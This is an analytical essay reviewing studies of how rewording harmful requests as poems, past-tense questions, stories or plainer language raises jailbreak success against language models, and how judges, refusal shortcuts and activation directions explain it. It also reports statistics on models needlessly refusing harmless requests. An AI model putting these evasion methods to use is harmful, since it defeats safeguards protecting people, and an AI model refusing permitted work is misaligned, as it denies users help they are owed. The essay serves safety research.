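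Outsiders cannot check how faithful the poems are to the original requests, because the team withheld the poems for security reasons. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, the security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed and said the team should release its data. Publishing working jailbreaks is dangerous, but the comparison is valid only if each poem makes the same request as the original. Giving vetted reviewers access would have addressed both concerns.

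The team did not assess filters separately, so the study provides little evidence about them. An answer labelled safe may result from either a filter or the model's trained refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of them and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the needless refusals. A low ASR in the poetry study could likewise reflect a good filter in front of a vulnerable model.

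The paper also reports some of its numbers inconsistently. The abstract says that verse raised the ASR by up to 18 times, which roughly matches the most affected model. The introduction says up to three times, but seven of the nine providers exceeded that. The text puts Claude models at 45–55% on the hand-written poems, but the table lists them at 10%, 35% and 45%. These discrepancies don't affect the main result, which the tables report consistently, but they make the tables a more reliable source of figures than the prose.

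### How a judge's errors can look like an effect of style

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 1,200 poems, served as one of the three judges and was one of the 25 models tested. The other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, were also tested. A judge might be lenient towards its own answers, and R1 might find poems it wrote easier to follow than other models do. The voting rule gives some protection against a lenient judge, since no judge could decide a label alone. There is also no obvious sign that the judges favoured their own answers, because their rates on the poems ranged from 9% for gpt-oss-120b to 68% for R1.

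The authors answer doubts about the judging mainly by saying that people checked it. Five annotators produced 2,100 labels for 600 of the answers, and the paper reports strong agreement between them and the judges. (The introduction says instead that people rated 5% of all outputs, which would be about 3,000.) The authors also think their rates are probably a lower bound, partly because their prose baseline of 8% is well below the 20% that MLCommons reported with its own evaluator. They concede that having people label every answer would probably change the absolute rates, but they expect the relative effects to hold.

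That expectation needs the judges to be equally accurate on answers to prose and answers to verse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula that shows why. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge labels unsafe, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels unsafe. Then

expected ASR = t × α + f × (1 − α)

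Suppose that 5% of the answers are harmful in both styles and that the judge catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 4% of the harmless answers to prose requests and 20% of the harmless answers to verse requests, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 8.3% for prose and 23.5% for verse. The ASR is nearly three times as high for verse only because the judge wrongly flags more harmless answers.

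Judging errors may well have inflated the gap, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. By the same formula, with the other figures as above, the judges would have to wrongly flag about 41% of the harmless answers to verse for errors alone to produce the 43% that the team measured. Five annotators would very likely have noticed that many errors in a sample spread across prompt types.

A judge can easily misgrade answers to poems. A model that receives a poem may reply with a comment on the imagery, a stanza of its own or a paraphrase too vague to act on. These replies give no usable help with a crime, but they are not refusals, so a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will count them. Chouldechova and colleagues relay an extreme case from an earlier study, whose judge passed responses containing only the marker for an unknown word or for the end of a text, until the researchers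 filtered them out. The rubric in the poetry study requires more than the absence of a refusal, but a reply that agrees to help and then offers platitudes could still count as compliant engagement.

Measured success rates can fall when a response must contain harmful content, and not merely avoid a refusal, to count as a success. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma models and at first counted every non-refusal as a success. The revised version also requires the judge to find the response harmful, and its success rates are lower, though the order of the generations did not change. Looking for stock refusal phrases at the start of an answer can also mismeasure refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, this method gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 Mini, compared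 with 20.9% when a judge assessed the whole answer, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational way, the method undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% compared with the judge's 11.5%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest of these audits, had people relabel 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 harmful (the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped). On a balanced subset, four other automated judges averaged only slightly better than chance. The human bar for "harmful" was also low, since annotators scored whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work.

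These results do not carry over directly to the poetry study, because the audit covered no verse, used specialised safety classifiers as judges, and took its answers from attacks that often garble the output. But the audit does show that good agreement on ordinary answers does not guarantee good agreement on strange ones. A separate human check of the answers to verse, with its own error rate, would resolve much of the doubt.

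### The past-tense study

Before the poetry study, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested whether a slight change of wording could defeat refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. For example, "How do I cheat at cards?" might become "How did people cheat at cards?" The ASR of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from 1% to 57% with a single try per request, and to 88% with up to 20 tries.

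The 57% is the figure to compare with the 1%, because repeated tries raise the ASR of any method. A request with a chance p of success on each try has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ of succeeding at least once in K tries. If each direct request had a 1% chance per try, even the direct requests would reach an ASR of 18% in 20 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to an older Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one answer judged a success for 83% of them. Some of those requests, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, were hardly harmful. The poetry study avoids this problem by trying each version once.

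The choice of judge also mattered a lot here. The 88% for GPT-4o came from a GPT-4 judge. For the same answers, a Llama 3 judge gave 65% and a simple rule-based judge gave 73%. The results from all three still showed a large rise over the direct requests.

The study is hard to reconcile with the unpredictability account, because a question in the past tense is short, plain and easy to predict. It fits benign association somewhat better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried the future tense and found a smaller rise. They suggested that models may treat historical questions as more innocent, or that the safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future. They also found that success was lower for subjects such as harassment, where telltale words tend to remain when the tense changes, as the shortcut account predicts.

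But changing the tense also affects the meaning. Historians and crime writers ask how people did things, and a model that answers them in general terms is not necessarily making a mistake. The authors saw such answers from OpenAI's o1 models, where many responses counted as successful attacks were of little use to an attacker. The paired requests in this study are therefore closely matched in vocabulary but less so in intent.

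A separate input filter on the o1 models blocked, on average, 78% of the requests in the present tense but only 27% in the past tense. The rewording therefore made the filter less effective, as well as weakening trained refusal. The researchers could not say why the filter was affected because they could not inspect it.

The authors then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals. When these made up 5% of the training examples, the ASR on requests held back for testing dropped from 74% to zero, as mismatched generalisation would predict. However, the model also refused 22% of harmless borderline requests, up from 3%. When they made up 2%, the model refused only 6% of harmless borderline requests, but the ASR was still 24%. The models and these rates date from 2024.

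### Folktales and the 2026 models

In January 2026, the Icaro Lab team followed up its poetry study with *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 40 short stories containing harmful material and asked 26 models, the 25 from the poetry study and one newer Gemini, for a literary analysis of each story. The overall attack success rate was 71.3%.

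The paper predicts that the tales will do better than equivalent requests in direct or fictional prose, but it reports no such requests, so the 71.3% has no paired baseline. The analysis task also gives the model a competing objective along with an unusual style, as the authors say, which makes the effect of style harder to isolate. Some of the harmful material was already in the prompt, so an answer that only restated it could count as unsafe without telling the user much that was new. The scope of the 71.3% is also unclear, because one caption attributes it to all 40 tales and others to the ten most successful, which would make it a selected result.

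The authors found no substantial effect of model size on the ASR for the tales, which was 66.4% for small models, 72.3% for medium ones and 71.8% for large ones. GPT-5 Nano gave no unsafe answers to the 20 hand-written poems but gave them to 38% of the tales. If caution with unusual input protected it from the poems, that caution did not extend to stories. The authors also note that models rarely identified the harmful content explicitly when they refused, and they suspect that these refusals came from general wariness rather than recognition of the harmful content.

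*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), from the same lab, is the closest to a replication on 2026 models. It reused the AILuminate requests, which a model reworded in five literary or scholarly styles, none of them verse. Across 31 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the ASR was 3.84% for the original requests and about 55% for the reworded ones. Individual models' rates ranged from 9% to 81%, so the newer models varied as widely as the older ones had.

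This benchmark has a prose baseline, which the folktale study lacked, but it shares other weaknesses with the earlier studies. Its prompts again give the model an interpretive task as well as changing the style. DeepSeek-V3.2 reworded the requests, helped to judge the answers and was itself under test. The judging instructions also favour high rates of "unsafe" verdicts. The judge sees the response but not the request, must choose "unsafe" when uncertain, and may choose "safe" only for responses that refuse, at least implicitly. A rambling essay that neither refuses nor helps fits neither label well, so the uncertainty rule favours "unsafe". The same rule applied to the answers to the original requests, but most of those were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to label.

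Even so, judging errors would have to be very large to produce a gap of 51 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the one model that verse had made safer, gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the reworded requests, more than Anthropic's larger and newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Smaller models had done better in the poetry study, and that pattern still held for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Haiku's resistance to poems was evidently not a general ability to recognize harmful intent regardless of style. No team outside the lab appears to have repeated the comparison of prose and verse on 2026 models.

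## Experiments that change one feature of the wording at a time

An experimenter can find out which feature of verse weakens refusals by changing one feature of a request and leaving the others alone. In an invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests in each of four versions, and the table gives the number of unsafe answers:

| | Alarming words kept | Alarming words replaced |
|---|---|---|
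| Unrhymed | 10 | 40 |
| Rhymed | 12 | 42 |

Full verse drew 42 unsafe answers and plain prose drew 10. The whole table shows that replacing the words accounts for 30 of the 32 extra answers and rhyme for 2, a breakdown that comparing only plain prose with full verse would not reveal.

An experimenter can rarely change one feature of a real text without changing others. Making two lines rhyme requires different words, which may change the meaning. Two features can also have the same effect. If rhyme and metre are each enough to get a model to answer a harmful request, removing either from a poem that has both will change nothing, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither matters. A careful study therefore also adds each feature alone to plain prose.

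### Taking the poems apart

Sorokoletova and colleagues removed poetic devices one at a time from poems that had drawn unsafe answers, and added them one at a time to prose requests that had drawn safe ones. They again used Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which had given unsafe answers to far more of their poems than of their prose requests. Following the literary theorist Yury Lotman, they sorted the devices into three levels. The first covers sound, vocabulary and syntax, the second covers rhyme, metre and stanza, and the third covers imagery. They counted a device as a cause only if changing it consistently changed whether the answer was judged safe.

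No single device was necessary or sufficient. Each test covered 30 pairs of poem and prose, and changing one device altered about 16% of the verdicts on average. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into refusals. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the team found that the cause in those seven cases was the loss of explicit words, which they had replaced with synonyms to make the lines rhyme. They then tested vocabulary directly. Moving the explicit terms out of the prose and into the poems changed the verdicts, while substituting moderately neutral terms did not.

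Thirty pairs are too few to show whether one poetic device matters more than another. Five changes in 30 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 34% for the true rate. Any edit can also change a borderline answer, and the team did not report how often an edit that left every poetic device in place would do so.

Even so, 16% is low compared with the effect of removing the whole style. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 563 poems but to only 125 prose requests, so at least three quarters of the poems that got unsafe answers had a prose original that the model handled safely. Either the effects of many devices add up, or something that changes along with all of them causes most of the difference.

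Sorokoletova and colleagues think poems get past safeguards both because irregularities accumulate and because metaphor replaces explicit vocabulary. Their evidence for the vocabulary explanation is better. For accumulation, they show a worked example. The model's answer stayed unsafe as they removed metrical devices and became safe only when hardly any poetic devices were left. By then the request was close to a plain statement of what the user wanted, so it had also become more explicit. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, and the researchers did not test the effect of length.

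The team prepared 20 further pairs of poems and prose requests on manipulation, cyber-offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and labelled the answers by hand. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose requests, a much smaller difference than in the paper's main result. Twenty pairs are too few to show that verse makes no difference on these subjects, but they are a reason not to assume that the large average effect holds for every subject.

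### Taking away the alarming words

If vocabulary matters this much, removing alarming words should produce more unsafe answers even without verse. Golchin and Wetter (2026), at the data-labelling company Labelbox, tested this in *Intent Laundering* using AdvBench and HarmBench, popular collections of harmful requests. They argue that these requests contain far more overt language than a real attacker would use, and that many are near copies of each other. By one measure, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another, and removing duplicates left only 207. A model that has learned to refuse one stock phrase can therefore look safe on a large part of the collection.

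In the first version of the paper, removing the overt language raised the mean attack success rate on AdvBench from 5.38% to 86.79%. A revised version tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and several older ones. In that version, the mean rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on alarming words, and that the usual benchmarks make models look safer than they are.

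The conclusion about benchmarks is well supported, since a test made of repetitive and overt requests provides little evidence about subtler ones. The conclusion about refusals depends on the rewording having preserved the intent and changed only the alarming words. But the rewording could also change the setting of the request, so the experiment did not isolate one feature.

It is unclear whether the reworded requests kept their original intent. Golchin and Wetter relied on the grading to catch any loss. They gave the judge a description of the harm each original request aimed at, and instructed it to rate an answer as safer if it no longer served that aim. An answer also had to be of practical use to count as a success, a stricter standard than the poetry study's. But a judge given the hidden purpose may find it in an answer that anyone else would consider harmless. GPT-5.1 did both the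 rewording and the judging. It also graded answers to the original requests under different instructions, which did not require practical use, so the rates before and after rewording are not strictly comparable. Independent readers could resolve much of this uncertainty by looking only at the reworded requests and saying what each one asks for.

Some of the language that Golchin and Wetter treat as a cue is also evidence of intent, a problem that better grading would not solve. Someone who asks how to do something "without getting caught" has revealed a purpose, and the same request without those words gives any reader less reason for suspicion. A model that responds to the difference is therefore not necessarily reacting only to surface wording. Restoring only the alarming words to the reworded requests would show how much those words contribute on their own.

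*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ran a pre-registered comparison of harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words. Harm multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 167, while alarming words multiplied them by about 9. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals depend mostly on alarming words, unless Golchin and Wetter's rewording removed much more than those words.

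*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) does the opposite, with a dataset that keeps the task fixed and varies the purpose. Each set of prompts contains a benign version of a task, a malicious version and a dual-use version that could serve either purpose, all matched in specificity and complexity. It also contains four paraphrases of the dual-use version. A model that responds to intent should change its answer when the purpose changes but treat the paraphrases alike, while a model that responds to wording might do the reverse. The developers had a language model classify the intent of every prompt and discarded the sets that still failed this check after revision, so the quality of the matching depends on that model's judgement.

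*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) estimates how much each word in the vocabulary raises or lowers refusal in eight models. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime are among the words that raise it most, and "poetic" and "whimsical" are among those that lower it most. The estimates come from the models' internal activations, but they also predicted changes in refusal on prompts and words that the researchers had held back. A lower refusal rate for requests containing "poetic" fits the benign-association account, in which a literary setting suggests that a request is harmless. This is only indirect evidence about verse, because a request can contain the word without being a poem, and most poems do not contain it.

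### Harmless requests that models refuse

A safeguard that relies on surface cues should also refuse harmless requests that contain them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced such refusals to the examples used in safety training. Most of the language in a harmful request is usually harmless. For example, they cite a request for help with a video of fake customer reviews, which contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can't tell from a single example which part was objectionable. The researchers call harmless language that comes to elicit refusals this way a "refusal trigger".

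To test the idea, they had GPT-4o take the harm out of each training request and keep the rest, and checked that GPT-4o was willing to answer the result. They also had it reword these harmless requests at three levels, each further from the training example than the last. They then took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, and gave it safety training that minimised

L = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests)

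The loss is large when the model finds the desired reply improbable. With α = 1, only the refusals count. With α = 0.2, the model also learns from harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The trained model refused the harmless requests at these rates:

| Harmless requests | Before training | After training, α = 1 | After training, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requests with the harm removed | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
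| Level 1 rewording | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 rewording | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 rewording | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The results for α = 1 are not very informative, because a model that learns only from refusals will refuse almost everything. With α = 0.2, the refusal rate for harmless requests falls from 71% to 45% as their wording moves away from the training examples. Llama 2 showed the same pattern after a related kind of training, with its refusal rate falling from 67% to 32%. Part of that gap existed before the training, when Llama 2 refused 22% of the closest requests and 3% of the most distant, but refusals still rose more for the closest requests (45 points) than for the most distant (29 points).

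The closeness of the wording may not explain the whole drop. The most distant versions also left out details, and a vaguer request may be easier to answer. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount them. But a separate measurement also suggests that closeness to the refusal triggers matters. In Koala, another set of harmless queries, the queries that the trained Llama 2 refused had hidden states more similar to those of the triggers than the queries it answered did.

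The researchers propose training the model to answer the triggers. When they balanced the refusals with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With only 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful training examples, it refused 1% of them. Its refusal rate on OrBench-H, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, fell from almost 100% to 59%. The model became slightly less safe, with the attack success rate on three collections of harmful requests rising from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%. The researchers say that the remedy brought refusals below their level before safety training, but their table shows refusals above that level on all five harmless benchmarks for this model.

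*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately planted a cue in the training data. From a set of 256 harmful requests, they chose a keyword that appeared in about 51. The training answers to those requests included an explicit statement of refusal, while the other answers gave only the reasons for not helping. The researchers repeated this for five keywords and tested the resulting models on 250 harmless requests that look harmful, 50 for each keyword. Training with a keyword made a model less willing to answer harmless requests containing that word and left its behaviour on the others largely unchanged. Because the researchers chose which word would accompany refusals, this is strong evidence that safety training can create a shortcut. The training sets were small and deliberately unbalanced, so the experiment does not show how strong such shortcuts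 are in commercial models.

Models in public use refuse some harmless requests, at rates that depend heavily on the subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, though some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports far higher rates on benign biology research prompts, 92% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but there were only 12 such prompts, each given to each model five times.

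These refusals may reflect company policy rather than a shortcut. A company may choose to refuse a whole area of biology because it cannot tell researchers from attackers. But *RefusalBench* also tested the same prompts in several framings. Over the full set of prompts, including harmful ones, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate ranged from 0% to 87% depending on the framing, while Sonnet 4.6's varied by less than seven percentage points. A policy about biology would not explain Nova's variation unless one of the framings was itself a reason for caution.

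### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In experiments using factual statements unrelated to safety, Shaib and colleagues found that models link sentence patterns to subject areas. They described each pattern by its part-of-speech template, the sentence's sequence of word classes. For "Where is Paris located?" the template is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

The researchers took pairs of names and terms from a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. They used a separate template for each of the 17 kinds of relation and kept the wording neutral so that no word would reveal the subject. In one template, the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 21,606 examples.

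In the test, the model had to supply the second item of a pair. The sentence used either the template that belonged to that subject area or one borrowed from another area. The researchers also varied the words. The version of OLMo 2 with seven billion parameters had these accuracies:

| Wording of the test sentence | Template from the same subject area | Template from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
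| As in training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words of the same classes | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With the training wording, the facts were the same in both columns and the borrowed sentence still said only that the two items were related, yet accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51. A model that had only memorised the pairs should have done equally well with any template. More strikingly, the model supplied the original answer almost as often with antonyms as with synonyms, even though the antonyms gave the sentence an opposite or absurd meaning, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" Greater size did not help, since the 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another area.

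The results for random words limit what one can conclude from this. Those sentences followed the template exactly, but accuracy dropped to 0.22 even within the subject area. The sentence pattern evidently affects the model only when the words make some sense together, so the model was not relying on syntax alone. The training data also tied each relation to a single template, a much tighter link than ordinary text probably contains.

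Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. On a task of identifying a short text's sentiment, OLMo 2's accuracy with synonyms was 0.85 for templates classed as familiar and 0.48 for the others. For GPT-4o it was 0.69 and 0.36. But the way templates were classed would produce some gap even in a model that had learned no link between syntax and subject. Without a full record of the training data, the researchers treated a template as familiar for a given text if the model had answered correctly with the exact wording. A combination that the model gets right once is likely to be easy, so the model will probably get it right again with synonyms. The researchers also call the GPT-4o results speculative, since they cannot confirm that the model trained on FlanV2.

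In a case study on safety, a sentence pattern from an unrelated subject sometimes lowered a model's refusal rate on harmful requests.

### Familiar styles

If unpredictable text is what weakens safeguards, very common phrasing should not. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found that it does. Many requests in safety benchmarks combine a phrase that names the harmful content with a stock phrase about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". The researchers, who are at MIT, call the stock phrase a style pattern and the difference it makes ASR inflation:

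ASR inflation = ASR(style pattern + harmful content) − ASR(harmful content alone)

Researchers collected 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its harmful core, using only words already in the request. Of the 36 models they tested, 32 gave more unsafe answers to the full requests than to the cores. The trend was much the same when two guard models replaced GPT-4o as the judge.

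Deleting words is less likely to change the subject than rewriting the whole request, but what remains may no longer be a request. For example, cutting "create a list of healthy snacks" to "healthy snacks" removes the instruction. A model given only the bare phrase might reply with a question or a general remark, which would count as safe. Some of the inflation may therefore come from the style pattern making the request clearer.

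Xiao and colleagues also ran a controlled test, adding six styles to 50 harmful aims they had prepared by hand. All six styles raised the average attack success rate, by 1.5 to 29 percentage points, but some raised it in only about half of the models.

To find out why models differed, the team looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. They measured each model's average attention to the style pattern and subtracted its average attention to the harmful content. Models with a larger difference tended to show more inflation, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.456 (0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking). The sample included 35 models, but there are far fewer independent observations because many of the models are closely related. Mistral's models were generally high on both measures, for example, and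 Google's Gemma models were generally low. The correlation also disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks, and researchers disagree about how well attention explains model behavior. Inflation had no significant correlation with a model's size or release date.

The instruction-tuning data for the OLMo models is public, so the team could count how often each style pattern's pairs of adjacent words appeared in it. The patterns overlapped more with this data for requests that showed inflation than for requests the models still refused. This is evidence against the unpredictability account, because models more easily predict phrases that are common in their training data.

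An overlap is only a correlation, so Xiao and colleagues tried to produce the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several versions of a set of 1,000 harmless instructions with answers. In one version every instruction asked for a list, and in another every instruction asked for a poem. Other versions kept the original variety of phrasing or had no style pattern. The team removed any answers with safety-related content. Every version raised the ASR, as harmless fine-tuning often does, but it rose most when the harmful test requests asked for the same style as the training instructions. Mixing in instructions without a style pattern reduced the effect. The results were similar for news stories and legal documents.

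Fine-tuning on a style should make requests in that style more predictable to the model. If the unpredictability account were right, refusals should then have become more reliable, or at least no less reliable, but they became less reliable. Mismatched generalisation and benign association both explain this result better, because the fine-tuning had given the model many harmless requests in the style and no refusals. The experiment does not exclude a separate effect of improbable text, since the team did not vary perplexity while holding the rest of the request constant. It also used prose requests for a poem, whereas the poetry study used requests written as poems, so it is weak evidence about how a model reads verse.

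To test whether the model was responding to a particular string of words, the team varied the wording and the meaning of the style pattern separately. After fine-tuning on "create a list", the model still had a significantly higher ASR on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. The rise was much smaller when test requests shared the wording but didn't ask for a list. The cue was therefore mainly the kind of answer the user wanted. This is still a surface cue because it doesn't make a request harmful, but a model has to understand the request to some extent to detect it.

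SafeStyle, the defence that Xiao and colleagues propose, follows from this diagnosis. It adds 50 harmful requests with refusals, worded in the same style as the rest of the fine-tuning data. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 instructions asking for poems, the ASR on harmful requests for poems rose by 39 points. Adding safety examples in their original wording limited the rise to 17 points. Style-matched examples worked better, as mismatched generalisation predicts, and left the ASR 1.5 points below its starting level. The ASR also fell below its starting level in all the other combinations of three models and six styles. In most cases the models learned the style about as well as they did without the defence.

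Style-matched safety examples had a smaller advantage over ordinary ones outside the training style. After fine-tuning on legal documents, the average attack success rate (ASR) over six styles fell by 1.5 points with matched safety examples and by 0.9 points with ordinary ones, but rose by 56 points without safety examples. The team measured usefulness on ordinary instructions, not on harmless requests that look harmful. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful past-tense requests, it also refused more harmless borderline requests, and style-matched refusals could have the same side effect.

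## What the model registers internally when refusal fails

When a model answers a harmful request that someone has reworded, it may have missed the harm, or it may have registered the harm and still not refused. The answer can look the same in both cases. As an invented illustration, suppose that the chance of refusing is σ(k × r − 3), where σ is the sigmoid function, r is how strongly the harm registers and k is how strongly that signal drives refusal:

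| Request | r | k | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3 | 2 | 95% |
| Reworded, so that the harm registers weakly | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Reworded, so that the signal has less effect | 3 | 2/3 | 27% |

Researchers cannot distinguish the second row from the third by attack success rate, so they have to look at the model's activations. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

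### Directions and steering

Researchers treat the activations at one token as the coordinates of a point. To find a direction for some property, they average the activations over requests that have it and over requests that lack it, then subtract:

direction = mean(harmful requests) − mean(harmless requests)

If each token's activations were only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (4, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1), the direction would be the difference, (3, 0). Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding (3, 0) to a harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 2), among the harmful ones. If the model's behaviour then changes, the direction has a causal effect. Reading the activations alone could not show this.

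In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used this method to find a "refusal direction". *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows their procedure, taking the activations at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction stopped models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Many researchers then assumed that the direction represented harmfulness, and that removing it made a harmful request look harmless to the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption.

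### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat program wraps each message in a template, with short markers before and after the user's text. Zhao and colleagues found that three models with seven or eight billion parameters refused fewer plain harmful requests when the closing markers were missing. Refusal rates fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. Because the requests had not changed, this suggests that the models form part of their refusal while processing the closing markers.

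The researchers therefore compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

Here h stands for a request's activations, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. A positive s means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. The model's mistakes are the informative cases, because in them harmfulness and refusal come apart:

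| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, but by the end of the template they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. These results are averages over many requests, so many individual requests may not fit the pattern.

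### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the template. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusal rates alone could not show whether the two directions had different effects inside the model.

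The researchers therefore devised a task in which the model should answer yes if it registers harm. After each request, they asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model was supposed to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The right answer for a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, is "No", which is also a word used in refusals.

Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction thus changed how the model classified the request, whereas the refusal direction mostly changed how likely it was to use refusing words.

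This is the best evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, but the experiment did not test the two directions in the same way. Zhao and colleagues steered along the harmfulness direction only at the tokens before the question, but along the refusal direction throughout the input, because steering along it had almost no effect when applied to the instruction alone. They also had to word the question differently for different models, and the models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They describe their result as an existence proof and say that models may also encode harmfulness and refusal in other, more interleaved ways.

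There may not be a single harmfulness direction either. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. When the researchers subtracted that category's harmfulness direction, the model answered "No" to all the harmful requests in the category. When they subtracted the direction for political campaigning instead, it answered "No" to only 32% of them. A harmfulness score based on a few subjects can therefore be a poor measure of harm in others.

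### Which bypassed requests still registered as harmful

Zhao and colleagues then applied the score at the end of the instruction, averaged over the layers, to harmful requests that the models had answered. They counted a request as registering if its score was positive:

| Harmful requests that the model answered | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a computed suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
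| In a ready-made jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Reworded persuasively | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| In plain wording | 94% | 59% | 55% |

Nearly all the requests with computed suffixes registered as harmful, so these jailbreaks seem to have worked mainly by weakening refusal, perhaps because a suffix leaves the original request intact. Persuasive rewording is closer to verse because it replaces much of the original wording, and between a quarter and more than half of those requests registered as harmless. Some may actually have become less harmful, since persuasion often gives a request an innocent purpose.

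In the last row, only a little over half of the plainly worded harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered had registered as harmful by this measure. Either the model did not recognize the rest as harmful, or the measure failed to detect that it had. The row therefore does not support saying that models generally recognize a request as harmful and answer anyway.

In another of the paper's tests, which used a moderation dataset published by OpenAI, the score based on Qwen2's activations identified only 22% of the sexual content. After the researchers added a small number of examples of such content to the harmful average, it identified 94%. They had not changed the model, so its activations must already have contained the information needed to identify that content. If a harmful poem scored low on a direction computed from prose, that could likewise mean that the direction did not fit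 verse.

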